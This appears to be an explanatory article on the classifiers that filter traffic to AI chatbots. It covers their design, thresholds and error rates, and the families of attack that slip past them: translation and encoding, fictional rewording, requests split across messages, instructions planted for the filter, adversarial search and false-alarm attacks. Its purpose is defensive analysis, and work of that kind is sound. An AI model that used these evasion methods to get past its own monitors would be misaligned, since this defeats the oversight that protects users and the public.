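# Attacks on the classifiers that monitor AI traffic, and why content filters are hard to make robust

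## How AI traffic is monitored and what counts as an attack

A monitoring classifier, or content filter, is an automated system that decides whether to allow, block or flag messages between a user and an AI model. Companies that offer large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run these classifiers alongside the models. Some classifiers detect spam or harassment. Others detect rarer and more dangerous content, mainly help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or breaking into computer systems. Most research on robustness concerns this second group.

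Developers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is not reliable enough to replace filters. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI system to give what its safeguards should withhold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study of filters for cyberattack requests, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they worked on monitoring because current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough. A filter adds a barrier outside the model and does not directly influence how the model behaves (Google Cloud, *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*), so a company can tighten or replace it without retraining the model.

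### One message through a guarded system

Suppose a user types a question. An input classifier reads it first and, if it looks dangerous, stops it before the model has produced a word. Otherwise the question goes to the model, which may refuse or answer. If it answers, a second classifier checks the result. An output classifier reads the answer alone, while an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when the answer would look innocent out of context. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the simplest version of this arrangement as

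Filter(Model(Filter(P))),

where P is the user's prompt, the inner filter checks what goes in and the outer filter checks what comes out.

Chatbots usually show their answers as the model writes them, so a check that waited for the last sentence would come too late. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To avoid that delay, the system's exchange classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) while the model is still producing it.

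Some filters check only part of the traffic. Google Cloud, for example, describes a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material that checks only the images in a request, not the model's output. That may be a sensible design for its purpose, but a description of a system's filter is incomplete unless it includes which part of the traffic the filter checks.

When a classifier raises an alarm, a company can block the answer, pass the request to another model, or let the main model answer under tighter instructions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a system that tells the user when a classifier has blocked a request to Claude Fable 5 and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add text to the system prompt,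 the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message.

Some checks run after a conversation has ended. Anthropic uses more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. This is account-level monitoring, which judges many interactions from one user or group at once and can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. Warnings and account closures may follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards around its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a related measure in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Later review cannot take back a harmful answer that has already reached the user, but it makes a long series of attempts riskier for the attacker because each attempt leaves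 a trace.

Anthropic also deliberately gives some users access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict, so the protection depends partly on how carefully the company chooses those users. OpenAI runs similar classifiers over the reasoning and actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. This raises the separate question of whether a model might evade its own overseers.

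### Kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of filter is a keyword rule, which blocks any message containing a listed word or phrase. It costs almost nothing to run and its behaviour is easy to explain. But because it matches words without interpreting them, it blocks a history student who names a nerve agent and misses someone who describes one without naming it. Hash matching is a similar method for images. Anthropic compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded pictures with databases of known abuse material, which works well for copies of known files but was not designed to detect new ones.

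Most text filters today are language models. Some are fairly small models trained further on examples of allowed and forbidden text, such as Meta's LlamaGuard and the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues trained from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Others, called prompted classifiers, are general models given a written instruction to judge the message, without further training. Kramár and colleagues did this with three versions of Google's Gemini. They tried eight alternative instructions and found no significant improvement, which suggests that careful wording alone will not improve such a filter much. Both types can take account of phrasing, context and, if the company supplies it, the earlier conversation. However, checking every message with a model as capable as the one being guarded could double the cost of the service.

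A linear probe avoids most of that cost because it reads no text. As the main model processes a message, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations, at every token. The probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and turns them into a score. In the simplest version, with x₁ to xₙ for the activations at the n tokens of a message and w for a list of weights learned from labelled examples, the score is

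(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n,

in other words the average of one score per token. Since the main model has to compute the activations anyway, the extra work is tiny. Kramár and colleagues' best probes reached an accuracy comparable to that of the prompted Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Because that formula averages over tokens, a short harmful passage inside a very long harmless one barely changes the result. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on short prompts. It missed 13.69% of short attack requests and 99.13% of attack requests placed among long stretches of computer code. They then tried probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. One variant caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected for further experiments missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23%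 of the harmless long prompts. A company can also combine methods in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Probes and many trained classifiers return a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how high a score is too high. That cut-off is the threshold. Two error rates describe what happens at any given setting:

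miss rate = harmful messages let through / all harmful messages

false alarm rate = harmless messages blocked or flagged / all harmless messages

The technical literature calls the miss rate the false negative rate and the false alarm rate the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold can only add to the messages that the classifier flags. Any harmful messages added lower the miss rate, and any harmless ones raise the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold does the reverse. To improve both rates at once, a developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Without the false alarm rate, a miss rate is therefore little evidence of how good a filter is, because a filter that blocks every message has a miss rate of zero.

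Developers often set the false alarm rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each system withstood attacks. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted each type of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A rise in the false alarm rate for ordinary users therefore counts ten times as much as an equal rise in the miss rate. Their justification is that real attacks are very rare, so even a small false alarm rate affects many innocent people.

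The low weight on the lookalike questions reflects the problem of dual use, where the same request can serve legitimate or harmful ends. For example, a programmer fixing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it may send the same request. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity prompts. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier flagged 0.3% and 14.09%. A filter's false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on whose traffic is measured, and security professionals will be wrongly flagged far more often than the average rate suggests. As a safety margin, some companies deliberately block requests that are probably harmless.

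### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful exchanges are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. In a hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and falsely flags 0.05% of the rest would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| Invented example, one day | Harmful | Harmless |
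|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,994,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flags are true, so more than 98 of every 100 people flagged have done nothing wrong, even though the classifier is good by any ordinary standard. Suppose the company lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99 of the 100, and the false alarm rate rises to 0.5%. This adds four catches and about 45,000 false alarms, and the share of true flags drops from just under 2% to about 0.2%.

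The false alarm rate in the example is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. The number of harmful exchanges in the example has no source, and the result is very sensitive to it. An estimate does exist for a more common kind of violation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with the company's harassment policy before any filter acts, which leaves about 4,660 violations in 10 million answers. A classifier with the same two error rates as in the example would catch about 4,430 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags would be right.

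Companies do not treat every flag as proof of guilt, partly because many flags are false alarms. If 98 of every 100 flags from a weapons filter are wrong, it would be absurd to close an account because of one flag, and even blocking the flagged answers would mostly affect legitimate users. Developers therefore try to keep false alarms extremely low, but each reduction makes it slightly easier for an attacker to avoid being flagged.

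### What an attack has to achieve

Getting a message past the classifier is only part of the attacker's job. The message must pass the input filter, the main model must answer instead of refusing, the answer must be correct and useful, and that answer must then pass the output or exchange filter. All of this has to happen in the same attempt. Written as probabilities,

P(success) = P(passes input filter) × P(model answers) × P(answer is useful) × P(passes output filter),

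where each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. To take invented numbers again, an attack that gets past each filter nine times in ten, wins an answer half the time and receives a useful one in half of those cases succeeds about 20% of the time. A test that looked only at the filters would report 81%.

Xin and colleagues argue that an attack should count as successful only if it passes both filters and a judge finds the resulting output harmful. They were criticizing earlier evaluations, which tested the model without its filters and so probably overstated what attackers could do. Testing a filter without the model can also overstate an attack's success. Text that lowers a classifier's score does not change the main model's training, so the model may still refuse a plainly dangerous request that gets past the filter. How much protection this adds depends on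 the model. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The requirement of a useful answer used to look like a strong protection too. An attacker who disguises a request heavily enough to confuse the safeguards may also confuse the model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way to measure this. Nobody can easily grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

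(accuracy without refusal training − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusal training.

Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's performance, while others that got past its refusals just as often cut its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

Newer models pay less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strength, with five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Multiple-choice questions are a kind test, and in a preliminary trial on a longer task that the model had to carry out step by step, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. So the tax has not vanished for all work. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rest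 a safety argument on it, and the trend in their data supports them. The usefulness of the answer remains a condition that a study should check, but a developer can no longer assume that a successful disguise ruins the answer. (For some harms it never mattered: an abusive message does not have to be accurate.)

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it a bigger problem than a jailbreak that works for one question. Studies define the term differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a strategy that consistently bypasses safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The headline result of their tests, however, uses a stricter standard, which requires answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to that of an unguarded model. They also classify as a "high-risk vulnerability" any attack that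 answers more than five of the eight with at least half the unguarded model's score for detail. Anthropic's definition of a "highly effective" universal jailbreak requires detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on the majority of questions. An attack that answers six of eight questions could therefore be universal by one of these standards but not by another, so a report that no universal jailbreak was found means little unless the reader knows which standard applied.

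In the cases so far, the attacker is the user. In prompt injection, the user is among the victims of a third party who hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping that the system will obey them as if they came from its user or operator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for users who try to override the operator's instructions. Below, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind. The planted text need not ask for anything that sounds dangerous. "Forward this message" does harm only because the wrong person wrote it, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects has little to detect.

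### Attackers and tests

How well a filter holds up depends on the attacker's access to the system and the feedback they get from it. Most attackers have black-box access, meaning they can see the system's responses but not its internals. If a company publishes its classifier, however, an attacker can study a copy for as long as they like without the company noticing. Announcing a block, as Claude Fable 5 does, is fair to honest users, but it also reveals to attackers that the filter stopped their last attempt, rather than the model.

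A monitor that misses few individual messages may still let through many people who keep trying. In a test of the safety monitor for OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts, but that figure does not account for users who try again with different wording, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. If each rewording were an independent 1.3% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one prompt past the monitor after 53 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests will fail however often they are reworded, an observant attacker learns from each failure and does better than chance, and a company that watches accounts may cut the series short. OpenAI's newer tests account for repeated tries by setting a budget of n attempts and counting the defence as successful only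 if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Skill is harder to measure, and finding a jailbreak takes different skills from using one. A technique that took an expert weeks to develop may work for anyone who can copy it.

Tests of filters can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed test uses a collection of attacks chosen in advance. It takes little effort, can be repeated, and allows a fair comparison between two filters, but developers can train on the attacks it contains. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its prompt injection tests of GPT-5.4, which came from the same data as the model's training and so could not show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a separate attacker model, which had supplied no training data, write half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. This helps, but those prompts were still written before the test began. In an adaptive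 test, the attacker designs or adjusts attacks against the particular defence being tested. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers do this when they probe the model, read its answers and change their approach. Adaptive tests take more effort, and they are hard to compare because their results depend on the attacker's ability and patience. But they are closer to what a deployed filter faces, because real attackers can also see what failed and try something else.

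## The families of attack and the weakness each one uses

Suppose a lemonade company runs a chatbot for its customers and the staff of its stands, using a model that can reproduce the company's secret recipe. To protect the recipe, the company trains an input classifier on a few thousand messages in which people asked for it, mostly in plain English, and an output classifier on texts that reveal it. Attackers can defeat or abuse these filters in at least seven ways. The attacks use different weaknesses, so fixing one weakness often does nothing about the others.

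MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends sorting jailbreaks by mechanism and giving each attack exactly one category, because overall scores can hide weakness against a single family. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) also sorts them by mechanism. For that study, 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome tried to make a small language model misbehave, and the researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations with techniques such as role play, persuasion and encoding. These labels mostly describe what a prompt does to the model. Flattery may persuade a model to answer, but it should do little against a separate classifier that only decides whether a text concerns the recipe. Someone who builds filters learns more by asking which property of the filter failed. Most of the students' conversations also needed more than one label, so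 it seems safer to treat the families as weaknesses that an attack can combine than as mutually exclusive categories.

### The filter and the model read different text

Some attacks use text that the model can interpret but the filter can't. If a customer writes to the lemonade chatbot in Amharic, the model understands the request, but the filter was trained on English and doesn't recognize it. Look-alike letters from another alphabet, words broken up by spaces and encoded text can have the same effect. So can a very long message, if the filter accepts fewer words than the model and misses the end.

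Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, described this problem before today's chatbots existed, in monitors that watch network traffic for break-ins. Data crosses a network in packets, which the receiving computer puts back together. A monitor on the line has to predict how the receiver will do this, for example which of two conflicting copies of a packet it will keep, and an attacker can exploit a wrong prediction. None of the four commercial monitors that other researchers tested in 1998 reassembled split packets correctly. Handley and colleagues proposed a normaliser, a device that rewrites traffic before it reaches the monitor or the receiver, so that only one reading is possible.

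Text normalisation applies the same idea to messages. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, replaces look-alike letters with their Latin equivalents, standardises punctuation, strips accents and invisible characters, and collapses extra spaces. The study found that it is better to train on raw text and normalise only when the detector runs, because cleaning the training data removes disguised examples the detector could have learned from.

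Normalisation can fully counter a disguise that its developers anticipated. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, look-alike letters changed 5.5% of the classifier's decisions, but none after normalisation. The researchers tested only disguises that they could generate themselves, however, and they say the result doesn't establish protection against an attacker who adapts. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a text cleaner built with knowledge of the character tricks in the test cut their success from 34.9% to 1.5%, while one that the researchers had frozen beforehand cut it only to 23.7%.

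Different disguises also need different steps to undo them. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, caught look-alike letters and invisible characters. It missed encoded instructions, which it would have needed to decode first, and only partly caught text an attacker had split across several fields. A company also can't block everything that looks encoded, because some of it is harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs disguised requests with harmless counterparts, such as a request to decode a friendly greeting, and a filter that reacts to the encoding alone would block both.

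Cleaning can also damage honest messages. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns robots that take written instructions, points out that spelling correction can turn a rare but valid object name into a common one. It also notes that Unicode normalisation, which standardises variant forms of characters, does not fix ordinary misspellings. The strongest cleaning method in that study matched each instruction to the nearest entry on a list of approved commands. This works only for systems that accept a small, fixed set of requests, so a general chatbot could not use it.

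The network normaliser changed the traffic for both the monitor and the receiver. If a company cleans only the filter's copy of a message and passes the original to the model, the filter and the model still read different texts. The defence then works only to the extent that the cleaned text matches how the model reads the original. Cleaning both copies avoids this but alters what honest users wrote. Handley and colleagues had the same difficulty, because one of their normalisations would have broken a standard tool for diagnosing network faults. They also expected attackers to target the normaliser itself, for instance by overloading it.

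Languages are harder to normalise than spelling. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, which are classifiers that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They translated only the user's request and left the agent's actions unchanged, so that any change in verdict would come from the language. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), translation into French changed about 1.5% of verdicts and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%, after subtracting the changes that a trivial difference in spacing also caused. One small guard caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic. Some medium-sized guards instead blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless actions.

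The guards built on the most capable models moved by about one point at most, though the researchers tried only some of them on the rarest languages. This is encouraging, but perhaps less so for chatbots. The most stable guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, because it had the agent's actions to judge. The lemonade filter has only the conversation to judge. Its developers can translate messages before filtering or train it on more languages, but the languages in which it is weakest will have the least training data and probably the worst translation.

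### Usual wording instead of meaning

Now the customer writes in plain English and asks for a story in which a character makes the lemonade. The filter and the model process the same words, but the input classifier was trained on typical requests for the recipe, and this one looks like a request for fiction. The output classifier may also fail if it was trained on ingredient lists, since a story can include every quantity without a list.

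A filter can be sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a safety classifier that rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as only 41% safe. Both are refusals, so presumably the word "unsafe" made the difference. They also had a language model reword answers to sensitive prompts and ran the results through six openly available filters. Depending on the filter, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe flipped in the other direction, so the inconsistency was greatest where it helps an attacker. Some of the flips may reflect real changes of meaning, because the small model that wrote the rewordings also judged whether they were faithful, and its looser setting was right only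 64% of the time when checked against human ratings.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results seem to point the other way. Six kinds of English rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more of their general-purpose guards' verdicts than the spacing control did. This may be partly because those guards could also see the agent's actions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also counted the share of all verdicts that changed, whereas Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer if any of its rewordings changed the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos' count is closer to what a filter has to withstand, because an attacker can keep trying.

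The obvious repair is more varied training data. Pinneri and Louizos went a step further and trained each filter to give all rewordings of an answer the same score. If p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n rewordings and t is a common target, the training reduces

(|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

When the target t was the average score, the filters became consistent partly by drifting towards rating everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a lower target whenever a few rewordings scored much safer than the rest. With this rule, the average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard filter fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly. On styles absent from training, such as legal prose and imitation Shakespeare, all six filters flipped less often on unsafe answers, but three flipped more often on safe ones.

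These were natural variations, though, and Pinneri and Louizos did not test the trained filters against attackers. Fiction and verse also change more than the phrasing. Fiction and role play were the most common approach among the Rome students, who used them in 51% of conversations. In May 2026, *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reported that Italian researchers had used poetic language to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said that poetry was only one of many styles that would work. A developer can add poems and then other styles to the training data, but probably cannot cover every style.

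### Harm in pieces

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss a request split across several messages. For example, a customer asks on Monday how many lemons go into a jug, on Tuesday whether the company uses brown sugar, and on Wednesday how long the mixture should stand. The filter passes all three questions because any curious person might ask one of them, and the customer assembles the complete recipe from the answers.

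The most successful of the seven attack families in Giarrusso and colleagues' collection uses the conversation's history, for example by starting innocently and escalating step by step. These attacks succeeded in 17.2% of conversations, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. The students were attacking one small model, so the absolute rates are unlikely to carry over to a large monitored service, but the result suggests that tests limited to single messages leave out an important part of the problem.

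The matching defence is to read the whole conversation, as an exchange classifier can, or to judge an account's messages together. Giarrusso and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. It recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included the researchers' classification of techniques. It missed about a fifth with either set of instructions. The test contained no harmless conversations, so some of the improvement may only reflect a greater tendency to flag any conversation.

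That would be a serious cost, because a filter that adds up suspicion over time also adds it up for innocent people. Suppose each of the three lemonade questions scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. Individually they all pass, while a running total sets off the alarm at the third question. A customer with several allergies would reach the same total by Wednesday. The Spokesman-Review article describes the same difficulty at full scale: companies have to follow an enormous volume of activity, and they are wary of barring legitimate users. Account monitoring did lead Anthropic to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude in an effort to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies, but by then the attempts had taken place. And a patient attacker can put each question to a different company's chatbot, in which case nobody holds the whole conversation. (Theorists have studied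 formally what any filter can achieve against split requests.)

### Text addressed to the classifier

Many filters are language models, which tend to follow instructions in the text they process. A customer could therefore add a note to their message telling the lemonade filter that head office has already approved it. A keyword rule would be immune to this because it cannot follow instructions. The weakness comes with the ability to understand context, which is the reason for using a language model as a filter.

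Maloyan's (2026) thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, covers the closely related case of models that grade other models' answers. It distinguishes attacks that give the judge a direct command from attacks that manipulate the content to shift the verdict. Developers can defend against commands by keeping the filter's instructions separate from the user's text and marking that text as material to be judged. This helps, but the model still processes both in a single sequence of tokens, so the separation depends on what the model learned in training and can fail. The defense also does nothing about manipulated content, which contains no command to ignore. For example, if the lemonade filter has learned that messages from head office are usually harmless, it may pass an attacker's message written in the same style.

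Another defence removes the words an attacker would target. In *Antares-Smaug*, the model under attack had to choose among named options. The researchers renamed these A, B, C and so on before each call, so that an option's name planted in the text no longer matched anything. For one group of planted sentences, this lowered the attack success rate from 36.8% to 26.0%. For another group, which used descriptions and decoys, the rate rose from 6.1% to 15.5%, so a defence can evidently make a system weaker against attacks it was not designed for.

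Maloyan also had several different models vote, and a committee of seven cut the success rate of an automated attack on the most vulnerable judge from 73.8% to 19.3%. The theory behind voting assumes that the members make mistakes independently. If an attack independently fools each of three judges 20% of the time, it fools a majority only 10.4% of the time. If it fools all three on the same messages, voting gains nothing. Independence is a strong assumption, because up to 62.6% of attacks in Maloyan's tests transferred from one openly available model to another. Using models from different families makes it more plausible, but the company has to pay for seven models to read every message.

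### Inputs found by automated search

A classifier learns from a limited number of examples but has to score any possible message, and it gets some of them wrong for no reason a person would recognise. A request for the lemonade recipe with a meaningless jumble of words attached might score as harmless because nothing in the training data resembled it. People rarely stumble on such inputs, but a program can search for them, most efficiently if the attacker has a copy of the classifier.

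Adversarial training is the standard response. Ordinary training lowers the classifier's average error on its examples. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst error within reach of each example. With x for a message, y for its correct label and f for the classifier, the developer looks for the f that minimises

average over (x, y) of [ the largest error of f(x′) against y, for any x′ that an allowed change makes from x ].

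To harden a classifier, developers attack it themselves, add the successful inputs to the training data with the correct labels, and train it again. The difficulty is deciding which changes to an input these attacks should cover. For images, a researcher can allow any change too small to see. Text has no equally natural limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning while changing thirty can leave it intact. A filter hardened against one set of changes may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

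*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) mentions two other defences from earlier research. One measures how unlikely a text is to be ordinary language, since automated search often produces gibberish. The other makes small random changes to a message, because a finely tuned input may stop working when a few words change. Both make attacks harder. However, the first would also flag some source code and very bad typing, and an attacker can restrict the search to fluent sentences.

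Keeping the classifier's internals secret gives only limited protection. When the Rome students tried automated triggers that earlier studies had found on other models, 12 of 51 attempts succeeded, the highest rate in the collection. The sample is small and comes from one small model, but the result agrees with Maloyan's finding that attacks transfer. A company can also limit how many attempts an account may make, which slows the search for an attacker who has no copy of the classifier.

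### Requests that do not reveal their purpose

A new employee at one of the stands asks the chatbot how to mix a batch because the job requires it, and a rival asks the same question in the same words. This is the dual-use problem again, and improving how the classifier interprets text won't solve it.

The arithmetic of evidence shows why. After the filter has read a message, the odds that the sender is a rival are

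(rivals / employees) × (share of rivals who would send this text / share of employees who would send it).

If both groups are equally likely to send the text, the second factor is 1 and the message doesn't help the filter distinguish between them. With one rival for every 99 employees, the chance that the sender is a rival is 1% both before and after the message arrives.

Security testing is the best-known real case. According to The Spokesman-Review, the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if users described the attack as an authorised test. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, expects a large number of attacks to eventually force AI companies to reconsider. How one judges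 this trade-off depends mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same help, and that can't be determined from the text of the requests either.

Evidence from outside the text, such as an identity check, can help. Suppose the lemonade company asks for a staff login that 95% of employees can provide and 10% of rivals have stolen. Among people who pass the check, the share of rivals falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The check also turns away about five of the 99 employees. In the real case, these would tend to be users such as independent researchers and small firms, who have a good reason for access but lack the paperwork. The check also doesn't stop people using stolen accounts or insiders, such as an employee who passes every check and then sells the recipe.

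### Harmless traffic made to look harmful

Some attackers try to make the filter block legitimate requests. If an attacker can insert a few odd words into a company's shared prompt template, and those words push the classifier's score above the threshold, the filter will block the company's ordinary requests.

Computer security has long distinguished integrity violations from availability violations. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines an integrity violation as one that gives the attacker access to something the classifier protects, and an availability violation as one that denies access to legitimate users. Spam filters were an early target of availability violations. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack, first published in 2008, that corrupted a spam filter's training so that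 every word in the dictionary got a higher spam score and ordinary mail began to look like spam. Attacks that cause false alarms in an already trained classifier got much less attention. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) noted that they were possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest".

Zhang and colleagues found that inserting about 30 characters, with no openly harmful content, made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. In this test, the attacker had a copy of the filter and could alter the template that the victim's software wraps around each request, for example after a phishing attack. These conditions are hard to meet, although anyone can get a copy of a filter that its developer has published.

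In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made filters reject legitimate requests without needing to break into anyone's software. They altered harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice, with a success rate of up to 84% against four image-and-text filters. An attacker could post such pictures on public websites and wait for people to use them. The alteration has to work with almost any text, because the attacker cannot know what a user will write next to the picture. Shi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has full access to the filter's internals.

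Developers can use adversarial training here too, with altered harmless examples labelled as harmless, and can have people review sudden waves of blocked messages. They should also measure the false alarm rate under attack, since a rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic may not hold for traffic that someone has tampered with. An attack that blocks only harmless messages could also lead to harmful ones getting through, because developers may be tempted to raise the threshold as a quick fix. Shi and colleagues worry about a similar effect on users, who may lose trust after repeated false alarms and switch the safety mechanism off.

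### What the families have in common

A filter predicts harm from a text, a picture or a model's internal activity, because the harm itself happens later, when someone uses the answer. It relies on a proxy, a set of features that accompanied harm in its training examples. For the lemonade filter, these might be English words for ingredients, a direct question, or a list of quantities. Such a proxy can be excellent on ordinary traffic, but an attacker chooses the input and so can look for a message where the proxy does not match the harm.

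Some defences, such as normalisation and varied training data, make the filter's proxy track harm more closely. Others, such as identity checks and limits on repeated attempts, restrict who can choose the input and how often. These restrictions are useful when the text is ambiguous, because they do not require the filter to interpret it better, but they burden honest users and fail once an attacker has a trusted account.

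Because attackers choose their method, a filter's overall miss rate can also understate how often they get through. Suppose the lemonade company tests its filter on equal numbers of seven kinds of disguised request, and the filter misses 1% of six kinds and 60% of the seventh. The overall miss rate is 9.4%, but an attacker who has found the seventh kind gets through 60% of the time and can tell others about it. This is a good reason to report results for each family separately, as MLCommons recommends. Even the 60% is an average over the attacks the testers included, and an attacker can use the best of those or invent a better one.

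## What theory says about the limits of filters

### Spam filtering as a game

Developers of spam filters had a similar problem two decades ago. They trained their filters on past mail, spammers changed their wording, and the developers had to rebuild the filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and knew of no earlier systematic approach. The adversary can alter spam but not honest mail, and each alteration has a cost. The two players try to maximise

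classifier's payoff = average over all messages of (value of the verdict to the classifier − cost of examining the message)

adversary's payoff = average over all messages of (value of the verdict to the adversary − cost of altering the message).

An adversary's cost can be a loss of usefulness rather than money. A spammer who disguises an advertisement until nobody can understand it sells nothing, so the adversary won't disguise a message if the cost would exceed the value of getting it delivered. The jailbreak tax is a similar loss for someone attacking an AI model, and it has fallen with newer models.

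Dalvi and colleagues tried the game on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each word it added, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The classifier gained a point for each correct verdict, lost a point for each spam message it missed and, in one version, lost ten for each honest message it blocked. An ordinary filter, which added up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 spam messages before the adversary changed anything and all 481 after the adversary added words.

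The filter had learned how often each word appeared in past spam, and the adversary changed those frequencies. Suppose the word "syntax" used to appear in 1 of every 1,000 spam messages and 20 of every 1,000 honest ones. A filter fitted to that mail treats the word as good evidence that a message is honest. If spammers discover this and put "syntax" in half their messages, the word becomes 25 times as common in spam as in honest mail, but the filter still treats it as evidence that a message is honest.

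A filter fitted to past data is therefore not the best reply to an adversary who knows about it. The best reply is a filter fitted to the spam that the adversary will send next. To judge a message x′, this filter needs to know

P(x′ | disguised spam) = sum of P(x | original spam) over every x that the adversary would turn into x′.

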